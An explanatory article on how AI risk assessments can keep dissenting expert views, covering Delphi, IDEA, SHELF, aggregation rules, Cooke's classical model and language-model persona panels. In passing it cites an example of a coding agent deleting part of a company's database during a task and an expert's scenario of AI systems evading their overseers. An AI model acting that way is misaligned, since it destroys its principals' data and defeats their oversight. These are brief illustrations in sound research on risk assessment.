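# Formal methods for incorporating dissenting views into AI risk assessments

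## What is a dissenting view, and where in a risk assessment can it be lost?

A risk assessment is a documented judgment of how likely and how severe certain harms are, written to inform a decision. Engineers write them for reactors, regulators for new medicines, and climate scientists for governments. The practice is young in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, and there are few statistics on past accidents, so assessors depend heavily on expert judgment. The experts often disagree, but the assessment body (the panel, agency, company team or outside evaluator that writes the assessment) must produce one document.

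For AI, international panels and companies do much of this work. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a broad review for governments, which world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 people write the text, and senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft.

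Companies assess their own models. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most leading developers also test new models for dangerous abilities and rely partly on the results when deciding whether to release them. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the company that test its models or review its assessment. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to new computers.

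### Dissent, consensus and uncertainty

A dissent, or minority position, is a participant's reasoned judgment that differs from the assessing body's stated conclusion. It becomes a minority opinion if the body publishes it with the assessment, usually signed and with reasons.

A consensus is ordinarily a conclusion that all participants accept. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), De Pryck and Hulme (2022) point out that people use the word for both a product and a process. The product is often a "lowest common denominator", the most that everyone can agree to. The process is the negotiation between people who read the same evidence differently. Even after a long and fair negotiation, a panel's text can leave out what several members think.

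Dissent also differs from uncertainty, because one expert alone can be uncertain but disagreement takes at least two. Suppose a body asks ten experts how likely it is that AI will cause a certain catastrophe within five years. On one panel, all ten answer "between 1% and 30%", so they agree that they know little. On another, nine answer 1% and the tenth answers 30%. A drafter could write "experts put the risk at 1% to 30%" about either panel, and a reader could not tell whether the experts were uncertain or disagreed. Yet the first panel needs more evidence, while on the second somebody should begin by asking the tenth expert to explain the higher estimate.

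Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, imagine a company that asks two experts what share of the next thirty winters will be snowy. In the first case, both experts say one half. In the second, one says a quarter and the other three quarters. In the third, both say "somewhere between a quarter and three quarters". If the company averages the estimates, it gets one half in both of the first two cases, which hides the conflict. If it reports a range instead, it gets the same range in the second and third cases and cannot tell conflict from imprecision. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* notes that an imprecise expert gives an interval, whereas two experts in conflict give separate numbers with a gap between them. The panel of nine and one has such a gap, since nobody on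 it believes that the risk is 10%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons in between. For each risk they knew about, the 272 participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their median scores for expected harm cluster around the middle level, "substantial", but they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 21.5% if nobody adds new safeguards, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study estimates the mean, and individual experts' estimates may fall far outside it.

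### What the experts disagree about

The tenth expert's 30% could have several sources, and they call for different responses.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether people have already lost jobs to AI. Studies of Denmark and the United States, which Bengio and colleagues review, found no link between AI use and overall employment, while others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, but economists who weigh them differently will describe AI's current effect on jobs differently. Better data on who uses AI at work would reduce their disagreement.

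Other disagreements concern models of what causes what, and the forecasts people draw from them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep pace, and expects well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, expects systems that rewrite themselves and argues that people would get no second try after an existential failure. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures.

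Experts can also appear to disagree because they define terms differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* documents how leading authors use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably or without defining them. The choice of threshold can change an estimate substantially. Saeri and colleagues counted one million deaths, or 100 billion dollars in losses, as catastrophic, and their experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments also asked different people, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. But if the tenth expert has a million deaths in mind and the other nine have extinction in mind, all ten may still agree about what is likely to happen.

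Finally, people disagree about values. For example, they disagree about whether the firms that supply computing power and data should answer for harms that arise when many AI systems interact. Saeri and colleagues class this as a largely normative dispute because the answer depends on how one weighs near causes against remote ones, which more data would not settle.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure how common each kind of disagreement is. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI risk, and compared optimists with pessimists. They looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. On existential risk, 40% of the roots were causal, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about facts and 11% were about values. On jobs, forecasts alone made up 48%. Values and definitions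 made up a larger share in the debate over AI companions, though that sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Podcast guests may argue differently before a general audience than they would on an assessment panel, but the pattern suggests that an assessment body should record the tenth expert's causal story along with the number. The researchers also counted 42.5% of the value premises and 32.3% of the causal ones as implicit.

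### Five points at which a minority view can disappear

The tenth expert may never be on the panel. If one specialist in ten holds the 30% view, a body that picks ten specialists at random will miss that view about 35% of the time. Selection is also seldom random. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel of general machine-learning researchers will therefore tend to express less concern than a panel of safety specialists, and is more likely to lack an alarmed expert. Saeri and colleagues warn of the opposite bias in their own study, where some experts nominated themselves and all of them rated severity only for risks in their own field. Both practices may favour people who are already worried, which would make sceptics more likely to be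 missing.

A dissenting view can next be lost through the choice of questions. If assessors ask only whether the catastrophe is more likely than not, all ten members of the panel of nine and one will give the same answer. Saeri and colleagues had a subtler problem with a question about harm to AI systems themselves, which some philosophers and researchers take seriously. None of the ten areas of harm on their scale covered it, so they told participants to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Participants found this difficult, and several explained in written comments that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Without those comments, the researchers would have had much less reason to suspect a problem. They left the ratings out of their main figures and cautioned that low scores do not mean the experts thought the risk unimportant.

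A dissenting view can also be lost when somebody combines the members' answers. If nine members answer 1% and one answers 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.9%. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot tell that one member said 30%.

Drafting can remove a view even when everyone in the room knows about it. All ten experts could sign the sentence "the risk is at least 1%", which accurately states what they agree on but omits the tenth expert's reasons. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) describes a similar omission in the IPCC's fourth assessment, of 2007. The scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left that contribution out, and their projection fell well below what observers later measured. Leaving out the disputed quantity altogether is a greater loss than leaving out one side's estimate of it.

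In the last stage, approval, government representatives and scientists go through the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line until they agree, and De Pryck and Hulme describe conflicts with governments that see their interests threatened. The rules allow formal minority reports on these summaries, but members rarely use them. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers decide which reviewers' comments to adopt, and the Chair has final responsibility. Bengio and colleagues note that competition can push companies developing AI to put speed ahead of risk management, and that these companies have incentives to withhold important information. The executives who decide on a release can therefore receive a tester's objection and not share it with anyone else.

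A remedy applied at one step does not recover dissent lost at an earlier one. Inviting signed minority opinions at the drafting stage, for example, does not bring in the views of an expert who was never recruited, or a concern that the questionnaire gave no way to record. These early losses are also the hardest to notice, because they leave no objection on file.

### Reasons for keeping dissent, and its costs

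One argument for keeping dissent is that it can make an assessment more accurate. The minority may be right, and even when it is wrong, its objections can make the majority check its assumptions. Dang argues that reporting only the majority view often obscures the conflicting lines of evidence behind it, and that readers understand a conclusion better when they can compare it with the alternative.

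There is a further reason to report dissent when the worst outcomes matter most. According to Saeri and colleagues, many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Nine members of the example panel are far below that line and one is far above it. An official who learns only the median or the mean will see no reason to act, while one who also learns of the tenth expert's 30% estimate can ask what it would cost to guard against the possibility that this expert is right before deciding whether to act. Critics of the IPCC's sea-level figures made the same argument about the "tails" of a probability distribution, the unlikely but extreme values that a search for agreement tends to exclude.

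Dissent can also affect the body's legitimacy, meaning the public's grounds for accepting its authority. De Pryck and Hulme report the view that credible minority opinions show that the procedure is fair, much as a court's ruling keeps its force when some judges dissent. They contrast this with the older view that science earns its authority when scientists present a united view.

Including dissent delays an assessment because members need time to argue over what an objection should say and how much space it should get. Opponents of a policy can then cite the published dissent as a reason to wait.

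Publishing dissent can also reduce readers' trust. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, showed 100 adults in Britain and the United States pairs of predictions from online bloggers, for example about whether a new medicine works. Some participants read that both bloggers put the chance at 30% to 70%. Others read that one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. Those who saw the conflict rated the sources as less credible and had weaker preferences for the option on offer, although the numbers spanned the same range. The study tested bloggers rather than a scientific panel, but a body that publishes its disagreements has to consider the risk of a similar loss of trust.

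A minority opinion can also give weak claims a platform. The body has to tell reasoned dissent from fringe views, which is notoriously difficult, while some outsiders have money at stake. Dang calls capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports, and cites industry-supported research on tobacco smoke as a documented case of biased science.

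## How do structured elicitation methods draw out minority judgments?

Structured expert judgment collects and combines expert estimates using a fixed, documented protocol. In the elicitation step, experts state their estimates, usually as probabilities or ranges. In an ordinary meeting, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% may keep quiet after hearing several senior colleagues say 1%. Three widely used protocols guard against this by having every expert write down an estimate before the group exchanges views, but they differ in how they treat the dissenting expert afterward.

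### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Scalable Delphi*. Experts read the same briefing and independently write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree and disagree and how the outliers reasoned. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

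Delphi keeps the tenth expert anonymous throughout, so nobody can dismiss the 30% because a junior person proposed it. But the experts never talk to each other directly, so they depend on the facilitator's summary. If it contains only the figures, the nine have no argument to consider, while the tenth learns that everybody else disagrees. Some versions of Delphi also ask for reasons only from people whose answers lie far from the middle, so the tenth expert has to justify 30% while the others don't have to justify 1%.

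Delphi allows an expert to repeat the same estimate in every round. The final report may still omit that estimate, because many Delphi studies publish only a median and a statement that the panel reached consensus.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. The organiser recruits a diverse group, and each expert studies the question alone and gives a private first estimate. The organiser then shows the group all the first estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

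The discussion lets the tenth expert question the other nine, which Delphi does not allow. They may find within minutes that they have been using different definitions of "catastrophe". Anyone who argues for 30% aloud gives up some anonymity, but the second estimate is private again, so an expert who stops arguing can still write 30%. Nobody needs to agree, because the formula combines the individual estimates into the group's figure. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the protocol on forecasts of geopolitical events and found that it performed well against the alternatives they tried.

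*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* recommends asking experts for four numbers on each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the ranges also help describe a disagreement. If the tenth expert's range runs from 5% to 50% and a colleague's from 0.1% to 8%, the two overlap, and their positions are closer than their best guesses of 30% and 1% suggest.

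### SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, at the University of Sheffield. Its experts also make individual judgments first, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on a single probability distribution. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the aim of the discussion as consensus.

The main SHELF protocol asks the group to judge what a "rational impartial observer" (RIO) would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts do not have to adopt the resulting distribution as their own belief. An observer who found the tenth expert's argument plausible might put most of the weight near 1% and leave a long tail reaching past 30%, while one who found it weak might end the tail at 5%.

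The tenth expert has more influence over the group's answer here than in Delphi, because a good argument can change the shape of the whole distribution. The expert is also under more pressure to give way, because the experts argue face to face and the exercise ends only when they settle on one answer. The workshop's records include the individual judgments, but the assessment normally uses the joint distribution. If the group cut the tail at 5%, readers of the assessment will not learn that anybody proposed 30% unless the body also publishes those records.

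### Do experts who revise their answers move toward the truth?

Convergence alone does not make a group's average more accurate. Suppose nine experts estimate a risk at 1% and a tenth estimates it at 30%, giving a mean of 3.9%. If each expert moves halfway toward the mean, the nine rise to about 2.5% and the tenth falls to about 17%, but the mean is still 3.9%. If instead only the tenth expert moves, halfway to the median of 1%, that estimate falls to 15.5% and the mean drops to about 2.5%, although nobody has produced new evidence. For the mean to improve, the experts further from the truth have to move more than those close to it.

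*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with a simple average of individual answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. A later experiment, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), found that accuracy rose between rounds when participants saw other people's answers or reasons, but not when they only answered again. The participants with the best first answers also changed them least.

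In the same experiment, the majority strongly influenced participants even when it was wrong, whether they saw statistics or written reasons. So Delphi improves accuracy on average, but it is least reliable when only a minority is right. An assessment body cannot tell from convergence alone whether the majority was right.

Experts' written reasons may not reveal the pull towards the group either. Lorenz and Fritz analysed the estimates of nine cybersecurity experts in a two-round study. Their measure of the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, yet fewer than 1% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the group's average. Because the true values are unknown, it is unclear whether the experts were learning from each other or merely conforming. A body that keeps the first-round estimates can at least see how much each expert's estimates changed.

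### The 2026 Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for self-nomination, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Views that are common inside those companies could therefore have been rare on the panel.

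The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Participants rated 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. They judged severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In the later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other participants' anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, so an expert who did nothing kept the same estimate.

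214 participants (79%) completed all three rounds. If people in the minority were more likely to drop out, the final panel would look more united than the original one.

Two experts who gave the same probability of catastrophe may have had very different events in mind, and only the written comments show this. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, so a global collapse of democracy counted as catastrophic, as did a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The level below, "severe", stopped at $10 billion, and one participant asked where a loss between the two figures belonged. The same participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. Another wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed the threshold.

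Without new safeguards, the experts' mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competition between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the means fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for centralisation of power and 7% for competition. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

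The paper doesn't report how much the estimates moved between rounds. It does report how far participants agreed at the end on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, both rated on five-point scales. The researchers declared a consensus if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and enough of them lay exactly on it (more than 60% according to the main text, more than 50% according to the supplement). Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the items met the test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Under this kind of rule, a panel of ten can count as agreed however far one expert's rating is from the other nine.

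After reading other experts' arguments, one participant raised a rating for schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Another kept theirs and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." For the question on AI pursuing its own goals, the summary included a minority argument that AI systems have no real goals. One participant replied at length, using the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task. The summary let other experts read and answer the minority's reasoning, which a median could not have conveyed.

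Saeri and colleagues published the panel's average severity distribution for each risk, which shows how many of 100 points the experts placed, on average, on each level of harm. They did not apply a consensus test to these ratings. The distribution preserves more information than a single number would, but it does not separate disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty. The average for catastrophe is 20 points whether every expert places 20 there or one in five places all 100 there and the rest place none. The researchers have also made their data public, so an analyst can look beyond the averages.

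The study kept some of the minority's reasons. Its supplement prints three to five anonymous comments on each risk. One selection criterion was that a comment reflect a pattern across several experts, which makes arguments raised by only one person less likely to appear. Several dissenting comments were still included. Most participants gave governments and regulators a high degree of responsibility, but one rated them "minimally responsible", arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Another compared blaming the developers of general-purpose AI for its misuse to blaming knife makers for stabbings. The comments appear without the commenters' ratings, so readers usually cannot match an argument to an estimate.

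These objections are harder to find in the shorter accounts of the study. The paper's main text illustrates its findings on responsibility with comments that support them. All five quotations on the subject on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also support the findings. An official who reads only the web page will not come across the judge or the knife maker. The study drew out and recorded minority reasons, but left them out of the parts that most people will read.

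### Expert estimates in models of AI cyber risk

Quantitative risk models break a question about catastrophe into parts, which gives experts more room to explain a disagreement than a single question does. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model describes one type of cyberattack and estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. The researchers first estimated these factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve increasingly difficult test problems.

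For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the procedure follows IDEA and that the same experts estimate every factor in a model. The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread also grew as the test problems became harder, so the experts disagreed most about the more capable AI systems.

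Breaking the question into parts helps a dissenting expert by showing where the disagreement lies. If the dissenter expects ten times as many attackers as the others do but accepts their figures for success and damage, the group can discuss what limits the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues favor publishing detailed numbers partly because experts can then "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", but they advise against using the exact results for decisions yet.

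The researchers' method of combining estimates also preserves a minority position for longer than averaging does. For each expert, a computer draws many random values from that expert's ranges for all the factors and calculates the resulting damage. The researchers then merge the results. If ten experts count equally, a tenth of the simulated outcomes come from one dissenting expert's estimates, and a chart can show them as a separate group. If the researchers averaged the ten estimates of each factor first, no simulated outcome would represent what that expert believes. The advantage disappears if the final report gives only the mean of the merged results.

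An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), shows that estimates can depend heavily on who sits on the panel. Two groups of experts estimated the probability that an attacker with help from a language model would succeed in developing malware, given a 25% chance without it. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the second group gave systematically lower answers, and the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That difference would have remained even if the members of each group had agreed perfectly with one another. An assessment body may therefore learn more about the range of expert opinion from two small panels than from one large panel that converges.

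Cost is the main obstacle to structured elicitation. Murray and colleagues ran their human study for only one of the nine models and used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities and total risk were lower, and their estimates showed less uncertainty. One human expert then checked the figures for implausible values. A single reviewer can catch errors this way, but could also remove an unusual estimate that was well-founded.

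### Can simulated experts disagree usefully?

In "Scalable Delphi", Lorenz and Fritz propose replacing the whole panel with one language model instructed to answer as five different people, such as a specialist in dissecting malware, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate and reasons. Another instance of the model, acting as facilitator, summarises the responses without names, and the personas then revise their answers. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. The language-model runs in the paper cost about 530 dollars in total.

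Most quantities in a risk model have no known true value, so the researchers tested the method on some that do. They took published scores of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity problems, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. They ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear match, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and problem sets, the correlation within each task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. The models had evidently been using these details from the briefing instead of guessing from the pattern of numbers.

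The panel's average performed well in this test, but the results show little about disagreement within the panel, because the researchers averaged a single round of answers and the personas never saw each other's reasons. An average can be accurate even if all five personas hold nearly the same view.

The researchers also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 percentage points of the first human panel on average, closer than the two human panels were to each other. The match was poorer for open-ended quantities. In one scenario with 10 attackers before AI, the median estimate for the number of attackers with the most capable AI was 30 among the human experts, 27 in the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 in the Claude panel. In a study of sea level rise from melting ice sheets, both simulated panels gave medians of about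 65 millimetres by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human experts' 120.

Several measurements suggest that the personas disagree only slightly. In the cyberattack study, the estimates of different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 after they saw the summary. When the same persona ran on different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. On the malware question, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. The choice of model therefore affects the answer more than the choice of persona. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the differences between models as better signs of uncertainty than the panel's final spread.

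On one question in the cyberattack study, a simulated expert in the minority moved toward the majority although it had read the question correctly. The panel had to estimate the average ransom in a successful attack. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of 550,000 dollars. The human experts all took the question to be about victims who pay, as its designers intended. Four of the five Claude personas multiplied the two figures and started from about 165,000 dollars. The fifth started from 550,000 and estimated 575,000 for the least capable AI. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that persona cut its figure to 275,000. It gave no argument about ransoms and wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

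The GPT-5.1 panel split four to one in the same way, but the lone persona kept its estimate and suggested that the others were answering a different question. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona on both panels gave an initial estimate within 6% of $550,000. The original disagreement had been about the wording, and a reader who saw only the Claude panel's final figures would have been less likely to notice this.

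An assessment body could sensibly run a simulated panel before the human experts meet, look at the first-round answers, and repair any question that the personas interpret in different ways. It could also collect the panel's arguments for high and low estimates and put them in the briefing. But a persona that answers 30% because of its instructions is not dissenting, because a dissent is a judgment that a participant actually holds. A persona is also unlikely to raise a concern that specialists know from their work but have never published. A dissenting human expert can object to a misleading summary or refuse to endorse the report, and a body that replaces human experts with personas loses that check.

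### AI-drafted group statements

An older line of research kept the human participants and used AI only to draft statements they might agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group privately wrote their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so that the system could select the one with the broadest support. The members then critiqued that statement, and the system revised it.

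The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together after the exercise. The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with that of the opinions and critiques, and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

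The critique round is the part most relevant to risk assessment, because participants can say what a draft leaves out while there is still time to change it. The tenth expert could point out that "the risk is at least 1%" omits the case for 30%. However, the experiments measured whether people liked and endorsed the statements, and public policy questions seldom have a known answer to check accuracy against. The system also searches for wording that most members will accept, which favours a mild reference to the minority over a full account of its reasons. An assessment body that borrowed the method could publish the agreed statement together with any critiques that remain after the final revision.

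## How much weight should a minority estimate get when judgments are combined?

Aggregation, or pooling, means combining the experts' estimates into one number by a stated rule. On the panel with nine estimates of 1% and one of 30%, the choice of rule can determine whether the body recommends action.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The panel's arithmetic mean is 3.9% and its median is 1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.4%. The analyst turns each probability into odds (1% is 1 to 99, and 30% is 3 to 7), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root, and turns the result back into a probability.

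Suppose officials will require an expensive safeguard if the risk is above 2%. They will require it if the analyst reports the mean, but not if the analyst reports either of the other two figures. The rules also differ in how many dissenters it takes to change the decision.

| Experts at 30% (the others at 1%) | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 1% |
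| 4 | 12.6% | 4.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

One dissenter is enough to push the mean over the 2% line, and two are enough to push the geometric mean over it. The median stays at 1% until half the panel dissents.

The mean is the right figure for officials who think that one of the ten experts has the correct probability but don't know which one. For them, there is a 10% chance that the risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is 1%, which averages to 3.9%. But experts also make mistakes, and for rare events the mistakes do not cancel out, because an expert who believes 1% can err upward by many percentage points but downward by at most one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) describes how random error pushes the mean toward 50% but does not do this to the median or, arguably, to an average of the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to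 the geometric mean.

The paper's remedy is to push an averaged forecast closer to 0 or 1. This tends to make forecasts more accurate, but it can sharply reduce the influence of a worried minority. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn the panel's 3.9% into 0.16%, which is lower than any of the ten experts' estimates.

The median does not depend on how far the outlier is from the other estimates. The panel's median is 1% whether the tenth expert answers 3%, 30% or 90%. This protects against a typing error or a misread question, but it also discards the estimate of an expert who knows something the others do not.

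The geometric mean depends on ratios, so high outliers move it only a little and low ones move it a lot. If the tenth expert answered 90%, the result would still be just under 2%. If the tenth expert answered 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only to 0.9%. If one expert answers exactly zero, the result is zero whatever the other nine answer, because the method multiplies the odds together. In a field where some people regard AI catastrophe as practically impossible, this rule gives the most confident sceptics a great deal of influence.

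The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the estimates are combined. Suppose all ten experts agree that a test result doubles the odds of catastrophe. With the arithmetic mean, the analyst gets 6.4% if each expert updates first, but 7.5% if the analyst averages the estimates first and then doubles the odds. The geometric mean gives 2.9% in either order. *Support for geometric pooling* describes a related result about experts who start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. Someone who updated on their opinions by Bayes' rule would not, except in trivial cases, arrive at a weighted average of those opinions.

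These arguments are most persuasive when the experts agree on how the world works and their estimates differ because of noise or private information. If the tenth expert has a different causal story, such as AI systems learning to evade their overseers, an intermediate figure matches nobody's story. The arithmetic mean is then easier to defend, because it gives that story a 10% chance of being true.

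Another problem arises when experts give ranges. Suppose nine experts say 0.5% to 2% and the tenth says 20% to 40%. An analyst might average the ten lower ends and the ten upper ends, which gives about 2.5% to 5.8%, a range that doesn't overlap with any expert's. Merging the experts' separate results, as Murray and colleagues did, keeps the tenth expert's view visible. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports results for averaged ranges from 33 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. A statistical test rejected the averaged ranges as inaccurate at the 5% level for 18 of the panels, and at the much stricter 0.1% level for nine.

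### Cooke's classical model

The methods described so far weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which weights experts by their performance. Experts answer the questions the body cares about and also a set of seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5% quantile (a value the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high), a median, and a 95% quantile.

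The three numbers divide the scale into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how well the actual percentages fit these. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy", because engineers hear "calibration" and assume somebody is adjusting the experts' answers.

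In a simplified example, ten seed questions each have a true value on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the true values lie between 30 and 45, two between 45 and 50, two between 50 and 55, and three between 55 and 70. Expert A answers 30, 50 and 70 every time, and expert B answers 45, 50 and 55. A's four bins then contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 true values, and B's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. B's ranges were supposed to capture nine true values in ten, but they missed six.

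The analyst compares the observed share in each bin, s, with the expected share, p, using this formula, where N is the number of seed questions and an empty bin adds nothing:

2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

For A this is 20 × 0.105, or 2.1, and for B it is 20 × 0.751, or 15.0. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the upper tail of a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins). A scores about 0.55 and B about 0.002. A does not get a perfect score because an accurate expert should miss about one answer in ten, and A missed none. A pattern of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score 0.83.

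Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over the whole scale. For each bin, the analyst divides the probability the expert put there by the share of the scale the bin covers, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by that probability. Adding up the bins gives 0.55 for A and 1.76 for B, whose ranges are much narrower. In a real study, the analyst averages this score over all the seed questions.

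Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the product of their two scores. A's product is about 0.30 and B's about 0.003, so even without a cut-off A would get 99% of the weight. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ by small multiples, so B cannot make up for poor calibration by giving more precise estimates. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke explain that under this weighting, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run by stating what they really believe.

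The number of people who hold a view therefore matters much less than under equal weights. A lone dissenter can prevail, but only by doing well on questions unrelated to the dissent. If the tenth expert performed like A and the other nine performed like B, the weighted average of their probabilities would be 27.5%. If the tenth performed like B and the other nine like A, it would be 1.0%.

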